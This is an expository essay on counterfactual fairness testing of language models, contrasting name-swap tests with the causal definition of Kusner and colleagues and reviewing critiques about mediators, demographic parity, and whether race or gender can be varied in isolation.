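# Counterfactual fairness tests for language models and their causal basis

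## What a counterfactual fairness test asks

A counterfactual fairness test checks whether an automated decision about a person depends on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that decisions should not be based on. The tester asks a language model (a program that has learned from a vast body of writing how to respond to prompts) to judge a text, then changes the words that reveal the attribute, asks again, and compares the two answers. Researchers often test hiring decisions this way, and also test decisions about lending, medical triage and pain treatment.

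The design is older than language models. In experiments called correspondence audits, labour economists sent employers résumés that were identical except for a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that the White-sounding names drew more call-backs. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used language models in place of employers. They built pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, employment history, age and gender but different first and last names, and had fourteen models score them against real US job postings. The race comparison alone used 24,024 paired postings per model.

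A swap test changes only the words that signal the protected attribute and leaves the rest of the prompt fixed. For example, it might give a model the same profile under two names that signal different races. If the model scores the profile at 80 under both names, it passes, and people usually take this to show that it ignored race. If the score drops to 74 under one name, the model fails, and people treat the six-point difference as discrimination.

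*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) presents a software-testing routine based on this reading. A pair of prompts passes if the two answers are similar enough, and a failure counts as a "fairness bug". With the similarity threshold set at 0.9, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, failed between 71% and 99% of its tests, depending on the kind of prompt. Discrimination probably doesn't account for most of these failures, because a model rarely words two free-form answers alike. Parziale and colleagues concede that two different answers may both be appropriate, and that a pair can pass despite a subtle bias.

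### The 2017 definition

The word "counterfactual" here has the exact meaning given in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017). That definition starts from a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that describe how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved background factors. The paper writes the model as a triple (U, V, F), where U is the background factors, V is the observable variables, and F is the equations, one per observable variable.

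The equations let us work out what would happen if something were different. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally cause it. Formally, we replace that variable's equation with the chosen value and leave every other equation unchanged. A randomised trial does this physically by assigning the drug with a coin toss, so that the patient's health and the doctor's hunches no longer affect who gets it.

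Changing a protected attribute in a causal model also changes the mediators but leaves the confounders as they were. A mediator is a variable through which the attribute affects the outcome. If sex affects who takes career breaks, and breaks shorten a work history, then work history is a mediator between sex and salary. A confounder is associated with the attribute and also affects the outcome, but the attribute does not cause it. Region of birth is a plausible example, since it is associated with ethnicity and can affect earnings but is not caused by ethnicity.

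Now let A be the protected attribute, X the other observed facts about a person, and Ŷ the prediction or decision. Write Ŷₐ for the prediction that would result if one set A to the value a and kept the person's background factors U as they are. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every x, a and y, and for every other value a′ that the attribute could take,

P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | X = x, A = a).

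The part after the bar is the same on both sides of the equation. It describes the actual person, with their actual attribute and record, even on the right-hand side, where the attribute takes another value. The test therefore compares a person with the same person in a world where the attribute had been different, and each decision must be equally likely in both.

Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps. Abduction infers the person's background factors from the observed data. Action replaces the attribute's value. Prediction then uses the remaining equations to calculate the values that everything downstream of the attribute would have had.

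Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor satisfies the definition if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly, but this restriction may leave little to predict with. Their main example predicts first-year grades using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They judged that race and sex affect the entrance exam score, the earlier grade average and the first-year grade, which left no observed feature to use. They instead inferred a hidden "knowledge" variable and predicted from that. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used all the features, including race and sex.

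The definition also applies to each person individually. Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule could treat two groups alike on average while discriminating strongly against half the individuals and strongly in favour of the other half. An audit that reports only a mean difference near zero can't rule out this kind of discrimination.

All of this rests on having the right equations, and data cannot settle which those are. Infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same observations, and Kusner and colleagues note that this remains so even with experimental data on every variable. They call the untestable parts of a causal model conjectures. (Whether this is the right definition, and whether it makes sense to vary a person's race at all, are disputes for the next section.)

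### The same person, or the same record

An example shows how much the definition differs from a swap test. Let A be 1 for members of a group that faces barriers in the job market and 0 for everyone else. Years of experience, W, follow the equation W = 4 − A + U, where belonging to the group reduces experience by one year and U represents everything else that affects a career. An employer's software computes score = 10W, without using A as an input.

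A woman with A = 1 and five years of experience scores 50. To find her counterfactual score, we first infer U from 5 = 4 − 1 + U, which gives U = 2. We then set A to 0, so her experience becomes 4 − 0 + 2 = 6 years and her score becomes 60. The software is counterfactually unfair to her by ten points because her score reflects the year of experience she lost to the barriers. A swap test changes A on her application but leaves her experience at five years, so her score stays at 50 and the software passes.

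A swap test can also report bias in a rule that is counterfactually fair. For example, the rule score = 10(W + A) adds back the lost year. She now gets 60, and she would also get 60 in the world where A had been 0, so the rule is counterfactually fair. But changing A alone lowers her score to 50, so a swap test reports a ten-point bias.

| | A | U | W | 10W | 10(W + A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
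| The woman as she is | 1 | 2 | 5 | 50 | 60 |
| The same woman, attribute changed and experience recomputed | 0 | 2 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Attribute changed on the application only | 0 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 50 |

The disagreement comes from the U in the bottom row. Under these equations, someone with A = 0 and five years of experience has a U of 1, so the swapped application describes a different person. Kusner and colleagues use the equation X = A + U to show that comparing two people who share X is different from comparing a person with her counterfactual self. They also give an example similar to the rule that gives a year back, in which an insurer sees who drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. Predicting accidents from car colour alone is unfair to that race. In a linear model, predicting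 from colour and race together is fair, because the weight on race cancels the part of the colour preference that race explains. The fair predictor must use race, so a test that edited only the race field would flag it.

Most tests of language models change only the record and cite the 2017 definition. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gave the word-swap version its own name, "counterfactual token fairness", and presented it as one form of the broader idea. It requires a text classifier to be robust to changes in the identity words in its input. Later work has tended to drop the word "token". Parziale and colleagues, for example, cite Kusner and colleagues for a definition in which the inputs are identical except for the attribute.

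Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, are more explicit about the step. They write out the 2017 condition, then build their two prompts by putting different demographic expressions into the same template. They keep the rest of the content the same, although under the 2017 condition some of it might also have differed.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, go further in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* and say that the definition "maps almost directly" onto matched résumés. They correctly describe the definition as holding fixed whatever the attribute does not affect. But matched résumés also hold schooling and work history fixed, so the mapping works only if race and sex do not affect these, and most people think they do.

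The full calculation is hard, which partly explains the preference for swaps. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tried both on two small tables, one about urinary infections in young children and one about reoffending. Their "flip" version changes only race. For the other version, they had a language model with eight billion parameters also alter whatever else in each record race would plausibly have affected. They then checked the results against a causal structure that was itself only estimated from the data. About 32% of the rewritten medical records and 23% of the criminal-justice records violated that structure. These tables have only six or seven columns, and a prose résumé contains far more that could change. Anderson and colleagues do not consider flips safe either, since changing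 race but nothing that goes with it can produce a record unlike any real one.

There is still a respectable case for the swap. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, argues for testing only whether the deployed system's own use of protected information changed a given decision. This takes two queries to the system per decision and no causal model of society, but it doesn't cover every source of disparity. In Barach's results, correcting the flagged decisions brought the groups' selection rates much closer together, but not to the ratio set out in US employment guidelines, because the features Barach had labelled as merit were still correlated with the protected ones, as experience is in the example above.

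### Society and the model

A swap test doesn't need a causal model of society because it experiments on the language model, a function that takes in a prompt and returns an output. Society is a separate causal system, in which people grow up, get names, go to school, find work and write things down. It produced both the facts on the résumé and the text from which the language model learned.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) drew this distinction in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, a paper on how to explain an algorithm's output. They use separate symbols for a person's true features and the inputs given to the algorithm. The two are ordinarily equal, but an experimenter can make them differ. The inputs cause the output regardless of what causes what in the outside world, and an experimenter needs no other causal knowledge to work out the effect of changing an input.

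They give the example of an algorithm that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs always agree, so x₂ predicts the output perfectly. But setting x₂ by hand does not change the output, which is the right result because the algorithm ignores x₂. Similarly, if a screening model reads only years of experience, and women in the population have fewer of them, its scores will correlate with sex. Editing the word "female" will leave the scores unchanged, which correctly shows that the model ignores the word but does not show whether the women lost those years unfairly.

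Editing a prompt is an intervention on the model. Some language models give varying answers to identical requests, so testers have to run each version several times or over many cases. Any difference that remains after accounting for chance is an effect of the edit, whether the model learned from careful personnel files or from decades of prejudice. Correlations in the training text may explain why the effect exists without casting doubt on it.

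Kusner and colleagues interpreted randomising the names on job applications as an intervention on one aspect of race, "race perception". In the causal model of society, this change comes very late, after any influence race has had on schooling and work.

### Where correlation still gets in

The experiment establishes that certain words changed the output. Testers want to conclude that race or gender changed it, but correlation can enter that inference through the cue, the edited text, and the link the model learned between a group and an output.

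The cue is whatever words signal group membership to the model. Names correlate with class as well as race, and Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship. A model that gives a lower score because of a name may be responding to any of these.

Keita and colleagues' experiment shows how much else can change along with a gender cue. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, giving the same work history, education and skills to, for example, Mrs. Emily Walker and Mr. Ryan Allen. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated a salary $899 higher on average for the male version. But the versions also differed in their pronouns and descriptions. The female version used "understanding" and "people manager", and the male version used "technical" and "technical lead". The researchers chose these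 words to reflect how people often describe women and men. They then varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four models in two recruiting roles. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. With the descriptions held equal, the male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter's role and in one of four in the senior expert's. Where that effect was large enough to detect, it made up between a third and three fifths of the whole gap. A reader who saw only the $899 figure would probably have attributed all of it to gender.

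Editing the text creates a different problem, which would remain even if a cue carried no social associations. An attribute can reach a language model only as wording, and a swap can replace a common phrase with a rare one, or the reverse. For example, changing "she" to "he" throughout a note about a pregnant patient produces a text that hardly anyone writes, and a model may respond to the oddity. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that replacing one word with another is a well-defined treatment in causal terms, but the resulting change in how the model reads the prompt is not well defined, because sentence structure and word statistics change along with the intended attribute. A tester could also change a patient's gender by editing either the pronouns or a line that states the gender, and the two edits may not have the same effect, so "the effect of gender" has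 no single value until the tester specifies the edit.

The test is meant to detect links that a model has learned between a cue and an output. Training text contains patterns that connect the two without reflecting anything relevant to the decision, and a model can pick them up. Yashwant and colleagues cite a well-known case that predates current models, in which an internal Amazon recruiting tool learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". The correlation became part of how the model works during training, so changing the word causes the score to change, and the correlation is not a flaw in the experiment.

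A swap test measures a single difference in score, which can reflect the group a name signals, the background it suggests, and how unusual the wording is. If a name suggests a poorer background, and the model lowers scores for that but raises them for the group, the two effects may cancel and the model passes. If an unusual phrase lowers the score, a model that has learned no association with the group can fail.

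## Deciding which causal effect to measure

Before choosing names or writing prompts, an auditor has to decide which effect the difference between two answers should measure. It could be the effect of the words themselves on the model, the effect of the group the model infers the person belongs to, or the full effect that belonging to the group has had on the person's life and record. These effects can differ a lot for the same applicant, and someone who complains of discrimination may mean any of them.

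Suppose a hiring model scores a woman's profile at 74 under her own name, which suggests that she is Black, and at 80 under a name that suggests she is White. The effect of the cue is then six points. Suppose the gap shrinks to two points when both versions say that she grew up in a wealthy suburb, because the model had been inferring her background from her name. An auditor who regards class as separate from race would put the effect of the perceived group at two points and attribute the other four to a bundled feature. Suppose also that barriers in the job market kept her from gaining a year of experience, which would have added ten points to her score. If she had been White, she would have had the extra year and probably the other name, and would have scored 90, so the full effect is sixteen points.

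### What each effect assumes

Measuring the effect of the cue requires the fewest assumptions. The auditor only has to change the cue, keep the rest of the prompt the same and account for random variation. The result supports a complaint that the system treats two applications differently because of a name, a pronoun or a label. But a name is not a protected attribute, so most auditors want to draw conclusions about race or sex.

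To do that, they have to assume that the cue conveys the person's group to the model and nothing else that matters. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sets out what the same inference requires when the decision-maker is human. Decision-makers must all share a single, distinct idea of each racial group. It must not matter how they came to perceive the candidate's race. One decision-maker's choice must not depend on the races of the candidates that others see.

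If these conditions hold, the result supports a complaint of unequal treatment, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. Judea Pearl, whose work on causal models underlies the 2017 definition, cites a US court decision for his test of discrimination, according to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019). The test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) traces the same causal notion through correspondence audits, algorithmic fairness criteria and US law.

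*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) points out that Title VII, the US statute on employment discrimination, covers cases where race or sex was a "motivating factor" alongside others, not only cases where it changed the decision. An auditor who counts only changed decisions could therefore miss evidence that a lawyer would want, such as a name that lowered the score of someone the system would have rejected anyway.

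Measuring the full effect requires the most from the auditor, who needs equations for how the attribute influenced schooling, work and everything else on the record. But the result can support a complaint that the decision passes on an earlier disadvantage, even if the system never took the person's group into account.

Even choosing whom to compare is hard. Jessica Hullman's *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* quotes an example from the philosopher Lily Hu about Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school. His White counterpart, Greg, might attend the same school and have a 3.7. He might have a 3.9, to allow for the grade gap between Black and White students at that school. Or he might attend a mostly White school nearby and have a 3.82, to allow for the national gap. Hu asks which Greg would show whether an employer treated Jamal fairly.

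The full effect also raises a moral question about who should bear the cost if a borrower defaults. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a business owner who is more likely to default on a loan because of prejudice in the local community. A counterfactually fair score would also take into account how the owner would have fared without that prejudice. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, concedes that the risk of default is real and that the loan may not benefit the owner, but argues that institutions should share the cost of failure, for example by using public or charitable funds to reduce what the borrower stands to lose. An auditor who asks for the full effect is therefore also taking a position on that question.

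### Auditing the system without a model of society

Barach's hiring audit, published in August 2026, is a good example of how much an auditor can do without modelling society. The auditor divides the features of an application into merit features, which a fair scorer may use, and protected features, which are the protected attributes and their close proxies. The system scores the application as it stands. The auditor then resets the protected features to the values of the favoured group and has the system score it again. The shift is

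Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′),

where s is the system's score, x is the application and x′ is the application after the reset. The audit flags the decision if the reset moves the application across the hiring cut-off.

This kind of test is practical for employers, who usually can't see inside a screening system they buy but can send it applications. It can also help a rejected candidate contest a single decision, for which an average across thousands of applicants is of little use. In an example from US census data, the system gave a woman a score of 28.1 and rejected her. After the audit reset her sex, race and age group, her score rose to 66.3, which was enough to advance.

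Barach tested the method on two logistic regressions, which are simple statistical models, rather than on language models. One was trained on census data and the other on criminal-justice records, and both had protected attributes among their inputs. In the census data, a reviewer who checked the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% for a reviewer who chose cases by group membership. This is less impressive than it sounds because Barach defines a harmed applicant as someone whose rejection the reset overturns, and then ranks decisions by the size of the shift from the same reset. The test shows that the audit sorts cases well by Barach's definition of harm, but not whether that definition captures discrimination.

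The case against this kind of audit is that it ignores unfairness carried by mediators, and Barach's results illustrate the problem. Changing every flagged decision in the census data raised women's selection rate from 8% of men's to 45%, and the rate for non-white applicants from 39% of the white rate to 58%. Both are still below the 80% threshold in US guidelines, and Barach traces the remaining gap to merit features such as education and weekly hours. If women work fewer paid hours because they do more unpaid care, a system that rewards long hours passes that inequality on. The audit can't detect this because it never changes the hours.

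The ratios also don't show how many applicants the correction harmed. The reset changed 8% of all decisions, but only 0.9% of decisions went from rejection to acceptance. The other 7.1% or so must have gone from acceptance to rejection, which is surprising for a reset to the favoured group's values. The system had accepted only 12.8% of applicants, so more than half of those accepted would have lost their places. These numbers are a good reason to follow Barach's recommendation to send flagged cases to human reviewers instead of correcting them automatically.

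A remaining gap may reflect confounders, or differences that an employer is entitled to consider, so it does not prove that the system is unfair. But the auditor has already taken a view on which differences those are by calling some features merit. Weinberger (2023) makes a similar point about résumé experiments in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. Race affects qualifications, so qualifications carry information about race, and an experimenter who holds them fixed is assuming that employers may use them without discriminating. Barach's audit avoids estimating a causal model of society but still depends on a judgement about which influences are acceptable.

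This trade-off seems reasonable if the question is whether a particular system uses race or sex against a particular applicant. Judging whether the whole hiring process is fair requires the full effect, or some substitute for it.

### Can equal outcome rates stand in for the full effect?

One possible substitute is demographic parity, which requires equal outcome rates across groups. For a yes-or-no decision, this means

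P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

An auditor can check this by counting, but it has some well-known faults as a standard of fairness. For example, Carey and Wu (2022) note in *The Fairness Field Guide* that an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully from one group and at random from the other. Still, if counterfactual fairness were equivalent to it, auditors could test for counterfactual fairness without a causal model.

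Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. They first argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Nothing in a causal model causes the background factors U, and in all the models they know of, nothing causes the protected attribute A either. They conclude that U and A are independent, so U has the same distribution in every group. A counterfactually fair predictor relies on U, so its predictions also have the same distribution in every group, as demographic parity requires.

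The proof of the converse starts with any predictor that satisfies parity. It treats the predictor's output, u, as the person's background factor and defines a new predictor that returns u. Parity guarantees that u is independent of A, as a background factor should be. Changing A while holding u fixed doesn't change the prediction, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair, and it makes exactly the same predictions as the old one.

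Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on law school data and two other datasets. Two simple methods that adjust each group's scores to a common distribution were fairer, more accurate and faster than three methods attributed to the 2017 paper. Silva objects that one of the three was not the original method, because it used every feature except the protected attributes, including features that those attributes affect.

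Silva's main reply is that neither implication holds in general. Counterfactual fairness need not produce parity if there are confounders. Changing a person's ethnicity in the causal model leaves their region of birth unchanged, so a counterfactually fair predictor may use the region. If people from one region get better predictions, and ethnic groups are spread unevenly across regions, the groups' average predictions will differ. Parity also need not follow from versions of counterfactual fairness that permit the attribute to act through some mediators. Kusner and colleagues had themselves derived parity only under certain conditions, including that any observed variable the predictor uses must be independent of the attribute, given the background factors the predictor uses.

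Silva also gives a counterexample to the claim that parity produces counterfactual fairness. Imagine that each person has two test scores, X₀ if A had been 0 and X₁ if A had been 1. We only ever see one of them. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the predictor measures how far a person is from their own group's average:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

where μ_A and σ_A are the average and standard deviation for the person's group. These predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Whether they are counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between X₀ and X₁.

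Someone with A = 0 who scored two standard deviations above the group average has Ŷ = 2. If ρ = 1, this person would also have been two standard deviations above average in the other group, and the prediction would stay at 2. If ρ = 0.5, the prediction in the other world would be 1 on average, and could be well above or below that. So the predictor is counterfactually fair in the first case and unfair in the second, though the observable data are identical. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody takes the test in both worlds. One of the two simple methods that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend performs the same standardisation and then rescales the result, so its counterfactual fairness also depends on ρ.

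According to Silva, the proof goes wrong by treating a mathematical construction as a real cause. Calling a prediction a background factor does not make it part of how anyone got their grades. Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipate this objection. They describe their construction as trivial, say they are free to choose the causal model, and cite an earlier result that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is specified. Their theorem is best read as a claim about what one can do with an invented model. An auditor wants to know what actually shaped the applicants, so Silva's reply seems decisive for auditing.

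The two standards coincide in some simple cases. In the earlier example, the rule that gives back the lost year of experience satisfies both if U has the same distribution in both groups. The equation for experience also determines how much experience each person would have had in the other group, which leaves no unknown correlation. Real records rarely guarantee this. Unequal outcome rates give an auditor a reason to investigate, but equal rates do not establish that the full effect is zero.

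### Can race or gender change while all else stays the same?

Some critics see a more basic problem than missing equations. An older objection, associated with the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, is that nobody can assign a race to a person as a doctor assigns a drug, so it makes no sense to call race a cause. Kohler-Hausmann's objection instead concerns what race is. She thinks the older objection misses the main problem because an experimenter can always change the signs of race.

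Kohler-Hausmann takes the constructivist view that slavery, segregation, immigration law and other practices created racial categories and gave them their meaning. On this view, changing the signs of race in a job application also changes what the rest of the application means. Suppose a Black candidate and a White candidate both list a high school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left large average differences between schools in Black and White neighbourhoods, and an employer who knows this may value the two diplomas differently. The experimenter could give the Black candidate a diploma from a well-known, mostly White school, but the employer might then make other assumptions, for instance about affirmative action. The experimenter therefore has no neutral way to make the candidates identical except for race. Kohler-Hausmann compares the attempt to asking how being Germany rather than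 Uruguay affects a country once its history, institutions, language and culture are removed.

She still thinks correspondence audits are valuable. In her view, their results count as evidence of discrimination because we already judge that candidates who present these credentials should get the same response. The experiment relies from the start on this moral judgement about what the groups are and how employers ought to treat them.

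Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to causal models, which assume that one causal mechanism can be changed without changing the others (modularity). They discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. A standard causal diagram has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. The diagram treats sex as a trait that would stay the same even if it had no influence on what people study.

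Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a mistake. They compare it to drawing "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass. Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, so if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism itself would be different. They argue that, in the same way, the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what sex means in our society. They propose diagrams that show what makes up a social category, to help people debate which treatment of its members is wrong.

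In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) extend the criticism to counterfactuals in general. To evaluate the claim that Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina, we compare the real world with similar worlds in which she is not Latina, and people can reasonably disagree about which worlds are similar. They also reject Kusner and colleagues' suggestion that an experimenter can intervene on "race perception", because there is no agreed account of what people perceive. They conclude that counterfactual fairness perhaps fits only the view that race is a biological attribute, which they consider scientifically outdated.

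It can be hard to decide what to hold fixed in a causal test of discrimination. Weinberger, who defends such tests, describes an employer who fires a man for being married to a man. If we change the man's sex but not his husband's, we get a woman married to a man, whom the employer would have kept. If we change his sex but keep the marriage same-sex, we get a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would also have fired. The first comparison suggests sex discrimination, and the second suggests discrimination by sexual orientation alone. We can't tell from the employer's behaviour which comparison to make. The choice depends on whether orientation is part of the social category of sex, and on why the law protects sex at all.

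### Four replies

The most influential reply treats the decision-maker, rather than the candidate, as the subject of the experiment. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effect of a perceived trait instead of the actual one. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The researcher may then hold fixed, as background, everything that happened earlier, including the candidate's education. An experimenter can easily vary what an employer sees, so the objection about assigning race no longer applies. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference.

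Kohler-Hausmann answers that the same difficulty applies to the decision-maker's perception, because an employer does not perceive a neutral set of qualifications and then add a race to it. She also observes that this approach excludes by definition any effect race had on the candidate before the encounter. That exclusion may suit an auditor who wants to hold this employer responsible only for its own conduct, but it leaves out most of the effect for an auditor who wants to measure all of it.

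Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is a social construct and suggest dividing it into parts. A researcher can't vary all of race, but can vary exposure to one racial cue, such as a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the parts keep their effects once separated. Weinberger objects instead that a name is not part of a person's race in any useful sense, and that calling it one does not explain why experimenters choose the particular names they do.

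Weinberger proposes that such experiments manipulate a signal. Let C be the category, S the signal and Y the outcome. The experimenter sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different, and observes Y. A change in Y then shows an effect of the category through that signal, even though the applicant's race never changed. This also answers Kasirzadeh and Smart's claim that counterfactual tests require a biological view of race. Social conventions give a painting's authenticity its value. We can't turn a forgery into an original, but we can test whether authenticity affects the price by changing the catalogue description, and this test doesn't require authenticity to have a biological or physical basis.

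Weinberger acknowledges that the proposal has limits. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics restaged it with actors of the opposite gender, who copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People read a smile differently on a man and a woman, so this reaction does not settle whether Clinton's gender hurt her. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, but then his tone of voice may also need to change, and it becomes hard to say what should stay fixed. Weinberger concludes that claims about the effect of gender have no clear causal meaning when the list of signals is open-ended. The proposal also does not separate race from class.

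Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, avoid changing race altogether. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every causal mechanism as it is and ask what earlier conditions would have led to a different outcome. In their example, an employer offers a job to anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority. A minority applicant can only get an offer by being qualified, whereas a majority applicant gets one either way. Their criterion for groups is

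P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g′),

where S* is the imagined value of things a person could change, such as qualifications, Ŷ* is the imagined outcome, and g and g′ are two groups. It says that the routes to each outcome should be the same for both groups. If qualifications follow a bell curve and the cut-off is at the average, minority applicants who get offers are on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, while majority applicants are exactly at it. The employer fails the test, and nobody had to imagine an applicant of another race.

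This avoids the modularity assumption that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject, but it still requires a causal model and a decision about what people can change. Bynum and colleagues themselves ask whether the qualifications measure only what is morally relevant or also reflect unequal access to resources.

Silva answers the objection much more briefly, in a footnote, arguing that some aspects of race may be causes even though nobody can vary every aspect at once. This is a fair answer to Holland's argument, but Kohler-Hausmann had already granted that one can vary the signs of race and was asking what we can learn from the result.

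### When the decision-maker sees only text

The part of Greiner and Rubin's reply about timing works better for a language model than for a person. The model receives the whole prompt at once, and the auditor knows every word of it. Separate sessions can also prevent one candidate from affecting the decision about another, which is hard to guarantee with human employers. The part about perception is less secure. Sen and Wasow, whom Kohler-Hausmann quotes on this point, note that researchers control the signal they send but not what the subject perceives. An auditor can put a name in a prompt, but the model may not connect it with the intended group. Without evidence of what the model inferred, it is safer to report the effect of the cue.

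Weinberger's account fits this situation well because a short profile contains few signals, and an auditor can inspect all of them. The account requires that the signal reliably track the category outside the experiment. In the best-known résumé study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan checked this with birth records and a survey. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American but not recognised as such by respondents. A language model learned its associations from text, and they may not match those of survey respondents, so an auditor has to repeat the check for the model.

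The fit gets worse as the text gets longer. A covering letter may mention a women's engineering society, a church or a sport, and its style may also suggest who wrote it. An auditor who changes only the name may leave other signals that contradict it, but changing all of them also changes much else in the letter. The restaged debate had the same problem, and a long conversation with a chatbot is probably closer to the debate than to a résumé.

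Sen and Wasow's idea of separate components becomes easier to apply with a language model, since an auditor can test every combination of name and school. This also makes part of Kohler-Hausmann's objection testable. Suppose a diploma from a prestigious school adds eight points to an application's score under a White-sounding name and three under a Black-sounding one. The credential's value then depends on the name, much as she expects it to with employers. There is no single effect of race alone to report, but the auditor can report both numbers, and the five-point difference may be the most useful finding.

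An auditor could also adapt the approach of Bynum and colleagues by keeping each name fixed and adding experience to the record until the model recommends an interview. If it recommends one after five years under one name and after six under another, the second applicant needs an extra year of experience to get the same result. The auditor can then describe how the model treats each applicant without claiming that they are the same person with a different race. However, the names still carry associations besides race, such as class. The auditor would also need to know about the job market to say whether a sixth year of experience is equally hard for both applicants to get.

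None of this makes the full effect easier to measure, because the missing equations describe people's lives and are the same whether an employer or a language model reads the résumé. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that anyone who relies on such counterfactuals state what they take race to be, what they hold fixed, and why. In Hu's example, an auditor could submit all three versions of Greg and report how each compares with Jamal. If the model gives Jamal the same score as the Greg with a 3.7 and a lower score than the Greg with a 3.9, the verdict depends on which comparison is fair, and further queries to the model won't settle that.

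## Choosing how to signal race or gender

Auditors usually signal race or gender to a language model with a name, an explicit label such as "Black woman", a dialect, or an earlier conversation with someone from the group. They tend to pick one of these cues and report the result as the effect of race or gender, but recent experiments show that a different cue often gives a substantially different result.

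### Names from human audits

Tests usually signal race or gender with names because correspondence audits did, and the names often come from one experiment published in 2004. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with White-sounding names got one call-back for about every 10 résumés, and those with African-American-sounding names got one for about every 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan had considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation, but thought this would convey more than race.

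Names also convey more than race. The two economists chose names with the greatest racial imbalance in Massachusetts birth records, and those names also differ in class. Of the mothers who gave their daughters the White names, 91.7% had finished high school, compared with 61.0% for the Black names. The lowest figure for any White name in the experiment (Carrie, 80.7%) is above the highest for any Black name (Rasheed, 77.3%), so a comparison between the two sets can't separate race from class.

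Bertrand and Mullainathan instead looked for a class effect within each set of names. If employers were penalising a poor background, names from better-educated families should have drawn more call-backs than other names of the same race and sex. In all four groups they tended to draw fewer, although none of the correlations was statistically significant. For example, employers called back 2.2% of applicants named Aisha and 9.6% of those named Ebony, though mothers of Aishas were more likely to have finished high school. More common names did not systematically draw more call-backs either.

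These results are weak evidence against the idea that employers were reacting only to class or to unfamiliar names. Each group had nine names, and each male name went out on about 70 résumés. At a call-back rate of 6%, that is about four call-backs per name, so chance could easily hide a class effect.

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people online which race they associated with various names, and compared their answers with New York birth records. Respondents identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least educated mothers, but only 59.5% of the time when they came from the quarter with the most educated mothers. They identified Black first names as Black 75.0% of the time with no surname, 82.5% with a typically Black surname and 66.5% with a typically White one.

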